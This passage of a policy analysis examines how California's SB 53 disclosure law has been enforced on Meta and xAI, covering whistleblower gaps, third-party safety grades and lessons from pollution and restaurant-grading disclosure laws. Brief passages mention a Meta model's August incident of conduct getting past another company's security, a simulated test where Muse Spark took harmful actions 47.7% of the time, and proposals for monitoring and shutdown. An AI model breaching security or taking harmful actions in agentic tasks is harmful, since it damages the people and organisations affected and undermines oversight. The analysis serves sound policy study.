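Bonta's office has been adding staff for this work. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." By February he was describing an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program."

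No official is known to have accused Meta or xAI of violating SB 53. Meta may have complied, or its models may have fallen below the computing-power threshold. It may instead have broken the law without anyone outside the company noticing, for example by skipping a test.

xAI's lapses are easy to detect. Anyone can compare the two versions of its framework, or see that the Grok 4.5 card came out days after the model. Bonta's office may have stayed silent because it hasn't read the documents closely, thinks the lapses are too minor to pursue, or is investigating in private.

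Bonta's priorities probably matter too. In September he said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. Both companies had disclosed failures and warned about their own technology. Starting with them is sensible for an investigator, but it could teach a skeptical developer that disclosing less attracts less attention.

### Whistleblowers

Employees could tell the state what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can ask a court for a preliminary order against retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer must tell them about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in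 writing every year.

This limit gives a skeptical developer some control over how many people are protected. A company that assigns three employees to catastrophic risk may have only three who are covered. An engineer on another team who discovered that nobody had run a promised test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. One of those changes removed contractors. In Meta's August incident, an outside testing firm was the first to notice the breach. If one of the firm's employees had disagreed with Meta's handling of it and gone to the state, the law would not have protected them from retaliation.

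Jennifer Gibson, who runs Psst, which offers free legal help to technology workers, pointed to another gap during the Grok affair. Former X employees had told Business Insider in 2025 that they had seen Grok generate illegal sexual material. Gibson told The Markup that SB 53 would not protect people in their position, because it covers only staff who work on catastrophic risk. She somewhat overstates the problem, since the general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities, but people are less likely to speak up if they have to work out which law protects them.

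No employee of Meta or xAI is publicly known to have made a whistleblower complaint under SB 53. This is weak evidence that employees had nothing to report, because a complaint to a manager or the attorney general may never become public.

### What the state would need to check company claims

In *Trust but Verify*, their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider how California should implement SB 53. So far the state has trusted developers much more than it has checked them. The report recommends stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research.

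The report identifies three early choices that will shape how well the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort the incident information they receive. The choice of which companies to cover would determine whether Meta has to comply. The level of detail required matters most for xAI, whose June framework omits or barely mentions several required subjects. Sorting incidents will become harder if the state widens the reporting rules, because officials will have to tell harmless software faults from early warnings.

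xAI's claim that Grok 4.6 scored below its "safety thresholds" shows what checking would involve. An official would first need the document that defines those thresholds, then the original test results, and then enough expertise to judge whether the test could have detected the danger. Bonta's subpoena to OpenAI suggests that he could already demand the documents. Expertise is harder to get, because the state competes for it with the companies it oversees. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but Cuéllar, another of its writers, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI.

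Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, but their findings depend on the access they get. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the two nonprofits also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. A developer that gave catastrophic risk little weight could set narrower terms or decline to invite outside evaluators at all.

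California signed two laws in 2026 that address part of this problem. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Only Illinois will require audits, starting in 2028.

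A state report that Newsom commissioned after the summer's hacks proposes going much further. Under its plan, as described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would test models against state standards and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, and the company could then challenge the order in court.

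The same report proposes widening the range of reportable incidents, cutting the deadline to 48 hours, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. State assignment would matter especially at a skeptical company, which might otherwise pick the least demanding evaluator.

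OpenAI has also asked for part of this. In August, it called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule might well have covered Meta's August incident. The state's proposals need legislation, and lawmakers can introduce new bills starting December 7, 2026.

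## Outside scores of Meta and xAI, and whether the laws explain the changes

Three groups of outside researchers have scored Meta and xAI on safety or transparency, but only one has published scores that use evidence from after SB 53 took effect. In that assessment, Meta's grade rose slightly and xAI's fell to an F. These grades don't show that the law worked on Meta and failed on xAI, mainly because the reviewers judged xAI on documents older than the law.

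### The AI Safety Index

Eight AI researchers and governance experts graded eight companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), using evidence gathered up to November 8, 2025. Seven reviewers, six of them from the earlier panel, graded nine companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their evidence ran up to June 3, 2026, almost four weeks before xAI's latest framework took effect.

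The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators (35 in the earlier edition) in six domains. Reviewers give letter grades in the domains they know best and decide how much weight each indicator gets. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and averages them within each domain and then across domains. Meta's score rose from 1.10 (D) to 1.32 (D+), while xAI's fell from 1.17 (D) to 0.65.

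| Domain | Main evidence | Meta, winter 2025 to summer 2026 | xAI, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests that companies report having run | D to D+ | D to D- |
| Current harms | Outside tests of models, and known incidents | D+ to D- | F to F |
| Safety frameworks | Published documents | D+ to C- | D+ to D |
| Existential safety | Strategy, research and internal controls | F to F | F to F |
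| Governance and accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing policy and record | D to D+ | D to F |
| Information sharing | Disclosures, voluntary pledges and public positions | D- to D+ | C to D |

Reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing and with the threat scenarios in its April framework. They objected that Meta did not specify which test results would count as dangerous for chemical and biological weapons. They found its written whistleblowing policy reasonable but lowered the grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticizing it.

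They also complained that the framework gave Meta's board no stated power over releases. The institute published the index in July, and on August 10 Zuckerberg announced that the board would approve the safety criteria for releases. Meta may have planned this already, but if disclosure works through reputation, we would expect to see companies fix weaknesses soon after a public comparison.

Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment. The company had published nothing on whether its models could do AI research, and it had not tried hard enough to draw out their full abilities during tests. Its framework named nobody with the authority to stop a release and specified no action to take if a model exceeded its numerical limits, so reviewers called the limits "effectively non-binding." They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The F for current harms reflects the sexualized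 images Grok made of women and children.

### Why the grades say little about xAI and SB 53

The evidence sheets the institute gave its reviewers use xAI's framework of August 20, 2025, and leave out the December 30 version, in which xAI said it complied with SB 53. The sheets on information sharing list Grok 4.1 as xAI's model, although the company had published its report on Grok 4.20 in April. Meta's sheets use its April 2026 framework and Muse Spark. The reviewers therefore compared Meta's work from after SB 53 took effect with xAI's work from before.

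xAI's grade for its framework still fell from D+ to D, even though the August 2025 text was also the current one when the winter evidence closed. Either the reviewers became stricter or the change in the panel mattered. A difference of one step, such as Meta's rise from D to D+ in risk assessment, could easily have the same cause.

Of the two companies, only xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025, and only Meta answered it in 2026. Answering is one of the indicators for information sharing, and the answers supply much of the evidence on whistleblowing. Meta's scores rose and xAI's fell in both domains. The institute's finding on the Seoul promises changed in the same way, and in 2026 it listed Meta's framework as substantially implemented and xAI's as still in progress.

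xAI's silence may matter in its own right, since a company that stops answering questions about safety has become less open. But it does not show that xAI's testing got worse between the two editions.

Part of the grade also measures what a company's leaders believe. One indicator is whether they speak publicly about catastrophic AI risk. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Meta would lose marks on both because of Zuckerberg's views, however carefully it tested its models. The overall grade is therefore a poor measure of whether skeptics behave worse.

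Meta's grade fell by two steps in current harms, the domain closest to observable conduct, where outsiders run standard tests on the models. Some of that fall may come from two indicators the institute had just added, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which SB 53 does not address.

The risk assessment domain is more relevant to the law. The institute means it to cover tests a company has carried out, and Meta's improvement there is the index's best sign of a change in practice. However, most of the evidence comes from the company's own reports, which the institute says it has to assume are truthful.

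### Two assessments from before the law took effect

The nonprofit SaferAI scored only documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider." One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

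| Part of the framework | Meta | xAI | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| Governance | 15% | 16% | 20% |
| Overall | 21% | 16% | 18% |

Anthropic scored highest with only 34%, well short of SaferAI's deliberately demanding standard. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Of the twelve companies, xAI scored lowest on reducing risks. Meta and xAI did best at describing how a catastrophe might happen, a subject one might expect skeptics to avoid.

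Meta also finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, often warns about AI risk. Stelling and colleagues attribute the result to Meta's more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's looser wording. But they scored only whether a framework contained a commitment. A company could earn credit for setting a threshold even if it was far too high to be useful.

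Developers with good documents did not always behave well either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results. They also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and that xAI dropped the thresholds from the August 2025 version. When xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, it repeated something it had done before SB 53 existed.

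This study and the Safety Index do not confirm each other independently. The Future of Life Institute took the index's safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked at openness more broadly. It scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, including training data, computing power, energy use, testing and the effects of a model after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points, or about half, from the year before. The size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers had changed many of the indicators, but Meta also went from first to last among the six companies scored in every edition since 2023.

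Most of this has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it does show that Meta was becoming less open before SB 53 took effect, so its long safety reports in 2026 did not continue a trend. Meta published a great deal about the dangers of Muse Spark, which SB 53 addresses, but not how much computing power it had used to train the model, which SB 53 does not require it to disclose. This pattern is consistent with Meta responding to the law, but commercial secrecy could also explain it, because training details help competitors more than safety tests do.

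Wan and colleagues concluded that a company's transparency in 2025 depended mostly on how much the company cared about it, and much less on outside pressure. If disclosure laws work, outside pressure should matter more over time.

### What else could have caused the changes

In December 2025 Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, blamed the low winter grades on a lack of regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. California's law took effect weeks later, but the average score of the eight companies in both editions then fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta's rose. This does not refute Tegmark, because five months is a short time for a law to work and three of the eight companies are Chinese. But any effect of SB 53 has to be found in particular changes rather than in the average.

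| Date | Change | Related duty in SB 53 | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2025 | xAI added commitments to its framework and cited SB 53 | Publish a framework, from January 1 | EU Code of Practice, though xAI cited the California law |
| April 7, 2026 | xAI published a report on Grok 4.20 | Transparency report at release | Criticism over the missing report on Grok 4 |
| April 7, 2026 | Meta added loss of control, internal use and staff complaints to its framework | Address internal use and loss of oversight; run a channel for complaints | New AI leadership, and similar changes at rivals |
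| April 2026 | Meta published a long safety report on Muse Spark | Transparency report at release | A more capable model, and new AI leadership |
| June 30, 2026 | xAI reorganized its framework and dropped its numerical limits | None, but xAI had to publish its reasons | EU Code for the structure, but not for dropping the limits |
| July and August 2026 | xAI published its report within a week of launching Grok 4.5, and on the day it released Grok 4.6 | Transparency report at release | SpaceX's plan to sell shares |
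| October 2026 | Meta reported no harmful actions by Muse Wonder in a simulated test, after 47.7% for Muse Spark | None | Customers who want reliable agents |

The December revision is the strongest evidence that the law caused changes, because of its timing and because xAI named the statute. But the revision was to a document, and there is no outside evidence that the law also changed xAI's testing.

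European rules are a strong alternative explanation for xAI's later changes but a weak one for Meta's. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and Meta declined to sign the code. Signing is one way to show compliance with EU duties that took effect in August 2025.

Signatories of the EU Code must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk overlaps with the first three but does not mention manipulation, so a framework that covers manipulation is more likely to reflect European influence. Among the companies in the Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI signed at least the Code's safety chapter and have published frameworks. All four now cover manipulation. Meta does not, and reviewers criticized the company for failing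 to test for manipulation.

In its June framework, xAI adopted exactly these four risk areas and added the written security goal that the Code requires, but dropped or nearly dropped two subjects on California's list. Where the two sets of rules differ, xAI mostly followed Europe's.

The EU Code cannot explain why xAI dropped its numerical limits, because the Code calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so xAI may have given officials numbers that it did not publish.

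Meta's changes are harder to explain because several causes could have produced them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers expanded their frameworks in 2025, adding sections on misaligned models and on models that copy themselves. Meta may have added loss of control to keep up with these developers. Its AI leadership had also changed. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang co-wrote a paper warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta talked more about catastrophic risk after its 2025 reorganization.

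Wang's arrival is a good explanation for the parts of the framework that go beyond the law, such as the promise to publish a model spec. The law better explains the reports to authorities on internal use and the complaints procedure that borrows SB 53's wording. A new executive who cared about safety might have introduced both, but would have had no particular reason to use the statute's wording. Either cause could explain the testing. So could the model's capabilities, since a company has less to report about a model too weak to help anybody build a weapon.

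SpaceX's ownership of xAI makes the later evidence harder to interpret. Investors can sue a company over false statements, so the lawyers of a company preparing to sell shares would want timely, accurate model cards and would be wary of promises it might break. That could explain both the faster reports and the missing limits. SB 53 gives lawyers the same two incentives, so the changes could be due to the law, the share sale or both.

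Federal testing agreements could encourage a company to run more tests before a release, but they would not by themselves require it to publish the results. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. This was the most forceful federal action, and it gave every developer a reason to keep better safety records, whatever California required, but it came too late to explain the April documents.

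### Companies whose leaders are worried

Belief in catastrophic risk is not enough to make a company keep strict promises. Anthropic is among the developers that talk most about the danger, and in January 2026 Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe at about 25%. In February the company replaced its own binding commitments, including the one on pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. One reviewer for the Safety Index wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

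Google DeepMind has also dropped its framework's earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors release, provided it says so publicly and the overall risk of severe harm does not rise. Meta made its own softer changes in April 2026. The developers moved in the same direction although their leaders disagree about the danger, which suggests that competition mattered more than belief. A worried executive may even have an extra reason to keep going if he thinks a less careful company would otherwise take the lead.

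Anthropic's new policy was not weaker in every respect. It promises an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, and neither Meta nor xAI has promised anything similar. The reviewers raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B- despite their criticism, so a higher grade in that domain does not necessarily mean firmer limits.

Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025. It uses SB 53's figures for deaths and damage, and mainly covers models that Anthropic releases to others. Anthropic says its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean more extreme events. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, which is why it and the Midas Project can disagree about which one OpenAI has to follow. Even a company that supported SB 53 can meet the law with a document written for that purpose and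 base its real decisions on something else.

### What Mistral can and cannot show

The French developer Mistral looks like the natural comparison for Meta. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics" and the pursuit of human-level AI a "pseudo-religious endeavor." Mistral promised a framework in Seoul and signed the EU Code, but the Future of Life Institute found none published. The company came last in the index, with a score of 0.33.

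Meta published its first framework in February 2025, before SB 53 was law, to keep the same Seoul promise that Mistral broke. The law therefore cannot explain why only Meta of the two published a framework, even though California required one from Meta and not from Mistral. At most, it can explain why Meta's framework became fuller in 2026.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers Mistral, because nobody has established publicly whether the company meets the law's tests of computing power and revenue. The amended RAISE Act uses similar tests and is not yet in force. The EU Code applies to Mistral as a signatory, but the company could have sent a framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full. Its public silence therefore does not prove that it broke the Code, or that a legal duty has failed to change a skeptical developer's behavior.

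Mistral does show how little a voluntary promise can achieve. Stelling and colleagues counted six companies that had made the Seoul commitment but had not published a framework. One was the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Meta has a framework even though its leader is skeptical. If a leader's opinion decided whether a company published a framework, one would expect Z.ai to have one and Meta not to.

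These comparisons cannot measure the effect of SB 53, though a single clear exception is enough to disprove a simple rule, such as that worried leaders always keep firm promises. Only five of the nine companies in the index have published frameworks, and those five differ in size, products and exposure to European rules. Mistral and Z.ai also operate under different governments from Meta. The leading American developers, possibly including Meta, came under SB 53 on the same day, so there is no similar company to show what Meta or xAI would have done without it.

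## What earlier disclosure laws did to reluctant companies

Older disclosure laws allow comparisons that SB 53 does not. They covered thousands of factories or restaurants, and some took effect in one place while neighboring places had no such law. Since the 1990s, economists have used these differences to measure whether publishing information changes how reluctant businesses behave. Several of the laws seem to have worked, although later research has weakened some of the best-known results.

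### Toxic releases and share prices

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. It covers factories with at least ten full-time employees that make or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency puts the figures in a public database, so anyone can compare a factory's releases with a competitor's. The inventory does not limit releases, but even factory owners who think the chemicals are harmless must report them.

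*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the first Toxics Release Inventory figures came out in June 1989, journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported higher numbers. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. They fell by 54% from 1998 to 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

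These results suggest that investors can influence a company whose managers are indifferent to pollution. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, doubted this after studying oil refineries. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before the inventory, so a before-and-after comparison was impossible. Bui also found strong evidence that refineries had reduced their toxic releases as a byproduct of cutting ordinary air pollutants, which conventional rules required.

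She also found a flaw in the stock-market studies. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so other news that day could have moved many shares together, but the studies treated each company's loss as separate evidence. After Bui corrected for this, petroleum companies' losses were no longer statistically significant. Her correction does not settle what happened in other industries. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* reports that investors in chemical companies punished increases in emissions, while investors in electric utilities only rewarded decreases.

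Bui thought the inventory had probably worked because state and local governments used its figures to write stricter rules. Refineries in states with specific goals for reducing toxic releases had significantly lower emissions for their size. If she is right, the inventory is a good precedent for SB 53's aim of gathering evidence for later laws, but weaker support for the idea that embarrassment alone will change a company.

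The factories also supplied their own figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor readings. It also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of figures, more numbers begin with 1 than with 2, more with 2 than with 3, and so on. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that reporting on lead later became more accurate.

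### Factories that had to write a plan

In the 1990s, 14 states went further by requiring factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production and set its own goals and procedures, but the state prescribed neither the method nor the result. Coglianese and Nash (2006) call such rules management-based, because the rules are meant to change how a company runs itself. SB 53's framework requirement works much the same way.

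*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change production to create less waste. This is the most encouraging result for SB 53 because it suggests that compulsory planning can change what a company does even when the company sets its own goals.

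Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader group of state programs. These offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, and some states also charged filing fees or penalized plants that failed to report. Using data on nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, they estimated that the programs reduced a plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15%. Much of the benefit came from plants learning from others in the same industry. Fees and penalties made a difference only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

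One reason to expect less from safety frameworks than from pollution plans is that some safety work is unprofitable. A factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, so a manager who cared nothing about pollution could still profit from a good plan. Some AI safety work is also profitable, such as making agents reliable enough to sell. But filters against biological weapons bring in little money and sometimes annoy legitimate scientists.

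The planning laws also supplemented the Toxics Release Inventory, so if a plant wrote an impressive plan but its releases stayed the same, the next year's figures would show it. SB 53 requires a plan but has no equivalent of those yearly figures.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants for hygiene in January 1998, and restaurants displayed their A, B or C on a card visible to customers. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the hospitalization result was cited in 61% of the debates over adopting grades.

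Jin and Leslie compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. They made a similar comparison for digestive illnesses not caused by food, to allow for other trends in hospital admissions. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and saw that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Cases were already falling, and they dropped sharply across the region around 1998.

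They then ran the original analysis on Southern California counties that had not changed their grading rules and found a statistically identical "effect" of grades. They also found that the original calculation depended on foodborne and other digestive illnesses following the same trend outside Los Angeles, but foodborne illnesses were falling there while the others were rising. Between 1995 and 1999, foodborne hospitalizations fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, so Los Angeles had no extra decline to attribute to the grades.

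In their reply, also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of Southern California. They maintained that it was larger than in central and Northern California and suggested the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because they had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

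That does not prove that grades are useless. In a working-paper version of the study, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the better methods could miss a substantial effect, and they did not challenge the findings on inspection scores and customers. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, or at least better at passing inspections, without a measurable change in how many people fell ill.

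### The general argument over compulsory disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure," arguing that most people can neither understand nor use the flood of information it produces. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans, which overwhelm borrowers and do not stop predatory lending. Disclosure can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found report cards for heart surgery left patients worse off overall because of how hospitals chose whom to treat.

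Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who studied 18 disclosure policies, agree that many fail because of poor information and loopholes. But they think "targeted transparency" can work if it gives people a simple fact when they are making a decision, and those decisions then hurt or help the company. The reanalysis weakened their best example, the Los Angeles grade card.

Research in San Francisco gives them some support. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to receive a second alert.

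Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is weaker against SB 53 than against a mortgage form, because hardly anyone expects people to read a safety framework before using Grok. The readers who matter are officials, researchers, journalists and large customers. Zhu's comparison of framework versions and the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI show that such readers exist, but they can't compel a company to answer them.

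### The three fallacies in AI data disclosure

Shen and colleagues apply this older research to laws on AI training data. They describe three mistakes, which they call gaps, and use California's AB 2013 as a main example. The same mistakes are possible under SB 53. Shen's co-authors include Bommasani, a lead writer of the report behind SB 53, and Ho, a senior adviser on it, so some of the criticism comes from people who favor transparency.

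The first, the specification gap, arises when the information a law requires cannot serve the law's purpose. Writers, for example, cannot learn from the general summaries required by AB 2013 whether a company trained a model on their books. Someone judging whether a model could help make a pathogen needs to know the test, the score, whether the safeguards were on, and what score the company would consider dangerous. SB 53 does not specifically require any of these details.

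An enforcement gap exists when nobody makes sure that disclosures appear and are true. Food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure, have this problem. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and federal agencies later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

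AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is $2,500 per violation. A company that admits using copyrighted books might face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it may be cheaper to break the disclosure law. SB 53 does name an enforcer, and its maximum penalty is higher. But a developer that reports alarming test results may still worry that someone will use them against it in court after an accident.

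The impact gap remains even when disclosures are accurate, because a company may have no reason to change or may change in the wrong way. Customers cannot punish a company for a bad practice that all its competitors share. After the United States required labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring sesame was less risky for a company than leaving it out. xAI may have removed its numerical limits for a similar reason, to reduce its legal risk.

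Forced-labor laws show how weak a disclosure duty can be. California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 requires large retailers and manufacturers to publish what they do about slavery and trafficking among their suppliers. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires a similar yearly statement. A company can comply with either law by stating that it does nothing, and as originally passed neither set a fine for failing to publish. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act instead bans imports made with forced labor in China, regardless of the importer's stated standards.

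### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act compare

The earlier laws worked best when they produced comparable figures that someone could check and that reached people who could act on them. Penalties helped when regulators could detect violations.

| Condition | Toxics Release Inventory | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable numbers | Pounds of each listed chemical | None required | None required yet, but DIGIT, the new state office, could ask for more |
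| Audience able to act | Investors, neighbors and governments | Officials, researchers, investors and large customers | The same, plus an office that can write disclosure rules |
| Verification | Some air monitors and small quality surveys | No routine checks | A state research center can test released models |
| Penalties | Some states fined plants that failed to report | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

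The largest difference is that AI developers don't report comparable numbers. Investors in 1989 could rank chemical companies by their releases, but nobody can rank Meta and xAI by biological risk, because each chose its own tests. Both used the MASK honesty test, but xAI later changed the scoring. DIGIT could help by requiring developers to report the exact version of each test, the score, and whether safeguards were on.

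Inspectors visited restaurants' kitchens to grade them, though Ho had found in earlier work on New York that scores varied greatly between inspectors. AI developers mostly grade their own models, without the independent checks that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. Bui and Kapon's result on penalties suggests that, without such checks, a fine may get a model card published on time, because anyone can see the date, but do little to improve a test that only the company sees.

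### When the harm has not happened

Pollution happens every day, so a monitor can eventually contradict a false report, but catastrophes are too rare to provide the same check. If a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance, the careless developer still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99% for the careful one. A skeptical executive could cite that clean record as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary, and outsiders would have little evidence to dispute this.

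Even food poisoning was too rare and erratic to show reliably whether restaurant grades worked. California had only 910 foodborne hospitalizations in 1999 in Jin and Leslie's data. Ho and colleagues planned a randomized trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, with hospitalizations as a main outcome, but found that the trial would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. No state can run such a trial on AI catastrophes, and none will occur if the laws succeed.

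Regulators therefore have to measure the conditions that might lead to harm. A restaurant inspector checks the refrigerator's temperature before a customer falls ill. For AI, the equivalents would be testing models for dangerous abilities, trying to get around their safeguards, and reporting near misses, such as the theft of a model that nobody has yet misused. SB 53 leaves the testing to developers and does not require them to report most near misses.
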